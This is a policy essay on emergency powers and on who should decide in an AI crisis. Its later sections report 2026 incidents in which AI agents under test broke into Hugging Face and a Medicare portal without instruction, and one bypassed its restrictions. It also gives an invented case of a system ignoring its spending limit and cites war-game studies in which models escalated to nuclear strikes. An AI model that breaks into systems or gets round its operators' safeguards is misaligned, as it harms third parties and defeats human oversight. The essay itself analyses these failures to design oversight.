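Ackerman, a Yale law professor writing after the 2001 attacks, proposed that emergency powers lapse unless the legislature renewed them by larger and larger majorities. He did not want to replace an experienced president with a temporary dictator. The last column below assumes a legislature of 100 members, all voting.

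| Period | Approval needed | Votes that would end the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | None, so the executive acts alone | None |
| Next two or three months | A simple majority | 50 |
| Next two months | 60% | 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 21 |

The executive would need its opponents' support after a few months, which should make it more careful from the start. It would also be tempted to hide its mistakes from them. Ackerman therefore wanted opposition parties to hold most seats on the committees overseeing the emergency and to have immediate access to all documents. An inquest controlled by the opposition would report within a year of the emergency's end.

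South Africa already has a simpler version. Its parliament can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and extend it for up to three months by a simple majority, but each later extension needs a 60% majority. When Ackerman wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5%, and could have passed every extension alone.

The New York Review of Books objected that Ackerman's plan would let officials detain thousands of people without having to convince any court that they had grounds. The constitutional lawyers Tribe and Gudridge, in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, treated it as the most ambitious of many "elaborate superstructures" for dealing with emergencies. Vermeule (2006) argued in *Self-Defeating Proposals* that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own remedy. Politicians who pass repressive laws in a panic are indeed unlikely to restrain themselves at the same time,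 and Posner and Vermeule point out that Congress has seldom enforced the limits it placed on presidents in the 1970s.

A rule that protects minorities can also give them too much power, as Northern Ireland's cross-community vote did in November 2020. A minority of 21 in Ackerman's legislature could likewise block an extension even if the danger remained.

A larger gap in his plan, for the decisions discussed here, is that rising majorities only limit how long a power lasts. Ireland's ministers made their costly promise in one night, and no later vote could safely have withdrawn it. The Roman separation of roles is more useful in such cases because it applies before anyone acts.

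### What the disagreement depends on

Defenders of small-group decisions tend to assume that consulting more people takes too long, while critics tend to assume it takes little time. Both can be right about different cases. Tony Blair had about a year before the Iraq war, whereas the ministers who ordered the attack on the *General Belgrano* thought they might lose track of the ship within hours. In an epidemic, waiting even a week can lead to more deaths.

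The value of consulting also depends on what the excluded people know and on whether the group can correct a mistake. Suppose a wrong choice would do 100 units of damage, and a day's consultation would cut the chance of making it from 30% to 20%. The consultation would prevent an average of 10 units of damage, so it is worthwhile if the delay would do less damage than that. If the group could reverse a wrong choice and limit the damage to 20 units, the same consultation would prevent an average of only 2. Leaders should therefore consult more before a decision they cannot reverse, even when the deadline is the same.

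Posner and Vermeule argue that legislators defer to the executive because they know how little they understand about the danger. Executives often have better intelligence, but the group at the top may know less than officials elsewhere in government. Kan, for example, knew less about the radiation forecasts than some of his own officials did. People outside government also know things about their own lives that leaders may overlook, such as what a lockdown means for someone with a violent partner.

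The hardest disagreement is over whether accountability afterwards can make up for missing consent. The New Republic's *Executive Decision* describes Benjamin Kleinerman's view that a president should have no legal right to break the law in an emergency, because the public can judge him better if he must openly admit to breaking it. Ackerman thinks approval after the fact is not enough and wants legislators to keep voting while the emergency lasts. He cites the wartime detention of Japanese Americans to show how slowly courts and legislatures correct themselves. The Supreme Court ruled for the government in 1944, and Congress did not compensate the detainees until 1988.

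Later accountability can remove a leader, compensate some victims and make the next leader more careful, but it cannot give people back the chance to refuse the decision. That is tolerable with an elected government, because voters at least chose who would decide and can choose again. It is much less tolerable when voters did not choose the people deciding.

### Fast decisions about AI

An AI crisis is an emergency that is caused by the misuse, failure or loss of control of an AI system and requires decisions within hours or days. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, gives several examples. An autonomous weapon might misidentify a target and start a war, or the main AI providers might all fail at once and halt the banks and hospitals that depend on them.

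Company executives may be the first people able to act. Wilkinson and colleagues write that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. Shareholders can dismiss an executive and courts can award damages, but no electorate gave executives authority over the public. A company needs no public mandate to switch off its own product, just as a carmaker needs none to stop a production line. It has a much weaker case for acting without one when it exposes outsiders to a serious danger they have not accepted.

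A government has a better claim to decide, but only for its own citizens, because winning an election at home does not give a leader the consent of people abroad. Many poorer countries depend on AI technology from the United States or China, so an order from Washington or Beijing could disrupt a hospital whose patients can vote in neither country. The same problem arose before AI, when Kennedy's choices in 1962 endangered people across Europe.

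The experts have interests of their own. Irish bankers helped shape a guarantee that covered their own banks, and an AI company may play down a fault in its system or exaggerate one in a competitor's. The group needs the knowledge of the company's engineers, but their employer stands to gain or lose from the decision. The engineers can supply facts for others to check without having the final say.

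AI decisions also differ greatly in how far anyone can undo them.

| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | What may happen during a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a system | Mostly, though not the harm to users who relied on it | The system continues to do damage |
| Restrict it to known users | Yes | Other people continue to misuse it |
| Publish a model's weights, the numbers that allow others to run it | No, because people keep copies | Researchers and defenders wait longer for access |
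| Attack a country blamed for an AI-enabled strike | No | A second strike, if the blame is correct |

A few people can reasonably suspend a system before consulting anyone, provided others review the suspension soon. They have a far weaker case for publishing the weights in a hurry. Retaliation is harder to judge, because either delay or a mistake about who was responsible could be deadly.

Some AI failures may spread too fast for even a small group to discuss them. Scarry's approach is useful here because people can agree beforehand on what should trigger a shutdown. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly want governments to define the conditions for using crisis powers in advance, subject to democratic accountability. Wilkinson and colleagues also hope that a crisis will weaken vetoes and make international agreement possible. White's work gives a reason for caution, since a veto lost in an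 emergency may have protected people who will have no say in the new rules.

An objection to fast decisions by a few people also has to account for doing nothing, which is itself a decision. Suppose three executives learn on Friday night that someone is using their system to attack a power grid, and they leave it running until the board meets on Monday. They have made a choice for everyone who depends on that grid, and nobody consented to that either. Requiring consent only for action would favour leaving things as they are.

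This reply removes the presumption in favour of waiting, but it does not give the three executives a general right to decide. A company could use the same reasoning to rush out a dangerous system because a competitor might release one first. The reply is strongest for a temporary step that stops the harm and leaves the larger choice to people with more authority, and weakest for a step nobody can reverse, because the people affected cannot refuse it later.

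## Who would decide in an AI crisis, and how such a body could be built

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing them. OpenAI's staff did not know for weeks that a response was needed, and then they made the first decisions about it. Neither of the two best-documented break-ins did great harm, but they show who would hold the information and the power at the start of a real AI crisis.

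### Who knew about the break-ins, and when

A large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

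OpenAI could have stepped in earlier. Its August technical report traces unexpected communication among the agents back to May and says the agents caused an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or did not act on several such warnings.

OpenAI also oversaw the investigation. In Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), a spokesperson says the company's Safety and Security Committee was supervising the review with help from outside advisers. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore has to rely mainly on the company for what happened in May and June.

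On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. In late September it paused more work after another agent bypassed its restrictions. It is still unclear which executives ordered these pauses or whether a board committee had to approve them, so outsiders do not know whom to question about them.

In the other break-in, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the response using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. All times are Australian.

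| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in while reviewing old test runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email during a daily check |
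| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency, and takes the portal offline at 6 p.m. |
| 17 September | The agency briefs advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher |
| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and deputy prime minister find out, as does the national AI Safety Institute |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in, and the portal was closed almost 89 days after it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay between discovering and reporting the break-in to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking a suspicion before alarming a government is reasonable, but OpenAI did not need four weeks to telephone and say that the facts were uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late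 email* (2026) reports that OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, and said that Altman had not mentioned the matter. Altman may not have known about it.

The Australian government was slow as well. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact. That was fair for the risk to personal data, since investigators found no sign that the agent had seen personal records. But the rating did not account for the more worrying fact that an AI system had broken into a government computer without anyone telling it to. On 19 September one of Gallagher's staff asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. It had not, because it had been treating the matter as a cyber incident.

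Seven months earlier, The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) had warned of this, arguing that without its own plan for AI, Australia would fall back on its arrangements for cyberattacks and bring in the wrong people.

### What governments have in place

When that article appeared, China was the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and national guidelines set out severity levels and a four-phase response. This is more than most governments have, but it may not be enough, since Japan also had a detailed plan before the Fukushima disaster.

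In the United States, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's official term for AI.) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials. Vice President Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). By 16 October it had started work and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

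The force could become an inner circle in a crisis, since its members are senior and close to the president. But The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* points out that Trump did not say what powers it would have when he announced it, and its first job is to write a report. Days earlier, Trump and six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on how the companies would police themselves.

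The federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have also published ten sensible but voluntary practices for companies in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They include shutting down unwanted activity, keeping evidence, notifying the government and checking that a system is contained before restarting it.

In September the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, after Trump met President Xi Jinping. Wilkinson and colleagues had recommended such back-channels in March, comparing them to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the missile crisis. A channel helps two governments avoid misreading an incident, but each still needs to know who will answer the call and what that person may promise.

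Australia has gone furthest towards binding rules. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare incident. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes plans for a new regulator that could penalise companies and test their models independently. Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties. The review recommended only that ministers "consider" making reporting compulsory, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027.

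### When the body meets and who sits on it

None of these arrangements specifies which few people would make decisions in the first hours, so a government still has to design that group. It must first decide what would cause the group to meet. In a RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response.

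The American guidance has since defined a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. This would be a good threshold for reporting because it does not depend on how much damage the agent did, but if it were also used to summon ministers, they might have to meet every week. A better rule would require companies to telephone a duty officer within hours of any control incident. The officer would convene the body only if the incident was continuing and either an essential service was at risk or the company could not show that it could stop the incident. Settling this in advance would help avoid a delay like Kan's in declaring an emergency at Fukushima.

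Seven to nine members is a compromise. A group of five might lack the lawyer or the minister whose hospitals depend on the AI system, and in a group of fifteen, important facts known to only one person are more likely to go unmentioned. An elected leader should make the final decision, because voters can remove them. One seat should change with the crisis, going to the finance minister for a failure in banking, or the health minister for one in hospitals.

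The company's engineers have a conflict of interest, so they should answer questions and then leave. Government members can have one too. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes that Scott Kupor, one of the American force's leaders, was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and another, Emil Michael, was a senior executive at Uber. Banning such people would waste their knowledge of how companies work, but they should declare their investments and former employers in advance and step aside when one of those companies is involved.

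### Getting facts and objections into the room

The body should send two or three specialists to the company immediately, as Kan's government should have done with TEPCO. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest making national AI safety institutes the technical authority in a crisis, since many already test models under agreements with the companies. But an institute that needs a company's permission to see its models may hesitate to contradict it, so the specialists should have a legal right of access.

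The body also needs a neutral process manager, like George's custodian-manager, to run the meetings and tell outsiders what the body has decided. Clayton, for example, would find it hard to fill that role in the American force because he has argued publicly that "the risk of not being first is high".

The members should share facts that only one of them knows before anyone makes a recommendation. If they have half a day, they should also exchange opposing papers.

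A language model could also suggest objections, but research gives reason for caution about asking one what to do. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of rival countries. All five tended to escalate, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they chose nuclear strikes. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed substantially on particular actions. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other in simulated nuclear crises, and none ever chose to give in or withdraw.

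The games had invented stakes, and companies have since released more capable models, so the results cannot be used to predict what today's systems would advise. They do suggest using a model to look for options the group has missed and leaving the recommendation to people. In an AI crisis, the model should also come from a different developer than the failed system, in case both share a fault.

### Powers that run out

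Wilkinson and colleagues propose that governments be able to demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions on AI systems, subject to courts and strict transparency. A small body needs about that much power in the first few days. It should be able to suspend or restrict a system, but decisions to retaliate against another country, or to do anything else it cannot reverse, should go to the full cabinet or whoever normally has the authority.

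The process manager should send a dated written decision, with the main reasons, to everyone who has to carry it out. The leader of the opposition and two or three legislators should hear about the problem while the options are still open, and should be able to bring a specialist with security clearance. Any exception for urgent cases should set a deadline for telling them afterwards. The US Justice Department has a looser rule for its own prosecutors, who can skip notifying its new AI task force when there is an imminent threat to public safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. That exception does little harm inside one department, but a government could use the same one to keep legislators out altogether.

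Each order should lapse after 72 hours unless a committee of legislators extends it, and after two weeks only the full legislature should be able to extend it. Independent reviewers should then decide for themselves which events to examine. Some of these choices have much stronger evidence than others.

| Choice | Main precedent | Strength of the evidence | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger written in advance | Kan's delay in declaring an emergency | Fair, but from one case | None on the day |
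| Seven to nine members, one of them chosen for the crisis | British war cabinets; experiments on group size | Weak, because no study gives an ideal number | A few minutes |
| Company staff give facts and then leave | Irish bankers helping to shape the bank guarantee | Fair that interests colour advice, weak that this rule improves decisions | A few minutes |
| Government specialists inside the company | The joint headquarters at TEPCO | Good within one case | One to three hours |
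| Neutral process manager | George's custodian-manager; Carter's first two years | Weak to fair, with few clear examples | None, if already appointed |
| Organised dissent | The ExComm's opposing papers; experiments with students and managers | Good in experiments, limited in real crises | Ten minutes for a round of facts, half a day for papers |
| Only powers that can be reversed | The British and Irish bank rescues | Fair, though the two countries differed in other ways | None at first, but a second decision later |
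| Written decisions | The Falklands, Iraq and Signal cases | Good for later accountability, weak for better decisions | About 15 minutes |
| Early notice to legislators | Rockefeller's letter; Pelosi's objection in 2004 | Weak, since successes rarely become public | About an hour |
| Expiry and independent review | Roman dictators; Germany's four-week ordinances | Mostly argument, with little measurement | None in the first three days |

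### An invented case

Suppose a fictional company called Corvin runs an AI system that orders medicines for most of a country's hospitals. At six on a Friday evening, Corvin's staff find that the system has been placing large orders nobody requested and ignoring its spending limit. They can switch it off, but they don't know how the hospitals would cope without it.

Corvin calls the government's duty officer, who assembles eight people because the incident is continuing and an essential service is at risk:

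- the prime minister, who makes the final decision
- the home affairs minister
- the health minister, who has the seat that changes with the crisis
- a minister whose department is not involved, to speak for patients and others affected
- the head of the AI safety institute
- the head of the cyber security agency
- the government's chief legal adviser
- the process manager, who does not recommend a policy

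**First three hours.** The process manager starts a log and sends two specialists to Corvin. The prime minister sets a nine o'clock deadline for a first decision. Each member then offers one fact, and the health minister says that most hospitals have four days of medicine but only 36 hours of dialysis fluid. Corvin's chief engineer, who would prefer that staff approve each order by hand, answers questions and leaves. The health minister then points out that manual approval would need hundreds of pharmacists who have gone home for the weekend. At nine the prime minister suspends the system, and hospitals start ordering dialysis fluid by telephone.

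By hour six, the written order has reached Corvin and the hospitals. A public statement explains the suspension and says that nobody yet knows the cause. The process manager briefs the opposition leader and two senior legislators, one from each side, before the body considers how long the suspension should last. Their specialist asks about private clinics, which nobody had mentioned and which hold less stock than hospitals. The health ministry adds them to the telephone scheme.

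**Hour 24.** Corvin says it has fixed the fault and wants to restart on Saturday evening. One team has written the case for restarting and another the case against. Both accept that a second failure would do 300 units of harm, and that another full day of suspension would do 40 but allow a thorough repair. They disagree about the chance of a second failure. The specialists think it is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, which averages to 15%. The expected harm from restarting now is therefore 0.15 × 300 = 45 units, slightly more than the 40 from waiting.

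The specialists can find out which figure is right with a six-hour test, during which the suspension does 10 units of harm. If the figure is 5%, the body can restart, for a total expected harm of 10 + 15 = 25. If it is 25%, the body can keep the suspension in place for the rest of the day, for a total harm of 40. The average harm is 32.5, so the test is better than either team's proposal. At midnight the result is 5%, and the prime minister lets ten hospitals restart first.

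**Hours 30 to 72.** On Sunday the cyber agency finds weak signs that a foreign group tampered with the system. The home affairs minister wants to accuse a government publicly and retaliate. The process manager refers the question to the full cabinet because the body has no power to decide it. By Monday evening nobody has confirmed the suspicion, and most hospitals are using the system again. The order lapses, and the log goes to the reviewers.

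A committee like this is of little use unless someone tells it that there is an emergency. The case makes its job easier because Corvin noticed the problem, called at once and had a working off switch. In the Medicare incident, the company took weeks to notice, and the first message sat in an inbox for a day and a half.

### Speed, abuse and companies

Critics can fairly say three hours is far too long. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between discovering a software weakness and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

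If a failure could do its damage in minutes, engineers on duty or an automatic switch must be able to stop the system without the committee's approval. The committee would then decide whether to restart it. But false alarms can trigger an automatic switch. Suppose a dangerous failure happens on one day in 1,000, and an alarm detects 99% of such failures but also goes off on 1% of ordinary days. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real. The automatic response should therefore be mild wherever people depend on the system, perhaps blocking new actions but still letting hospitals read their records.

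A leader might also invent an emergency to gain these powers, or prolong one to keep them. A government that can suspend any AI system could use a minor incident as an excuse to punish a company that has criticised it, or to shut down a service its opponents use. As in the Roman arrangement, someone other than the leader should confirm that the conditions have been met. The head of the safety institute could do this, but only if the leader cannot easily dismiss them. A quick appeal to a court would also help. Abuse would still be possible, which is a good reason to keep the powers narrow. But without any such powers, the decision would stay with company executives, who face even less public scrutiny.

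The precedents may not apply well to companies. Nearly all of them come from governments, which have opposition parties, cabinets and parliaments. A chief executive has a board, which may care most about the company's value, and employees who risk their jobs by objecting. The advice about gathering facts should still apply, since much of it rests on experiments with ordinary groups, and TEPCO was a company. Asking executives to account for their decisions as ministers do is much less realistic when no outside body can compel them to answer.

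A company can give one named person the authority to stop a test and require that person to tell the government within hours. Somani and colleagues also recommend regular drills and protected channels for employees to report dangers. If the board commissions an outside investigation, the investigators should choose which dates to cover. Governments should follow the same rule for their own reviews. Australia published the recommendations of its Medicare review but withheld the findings.
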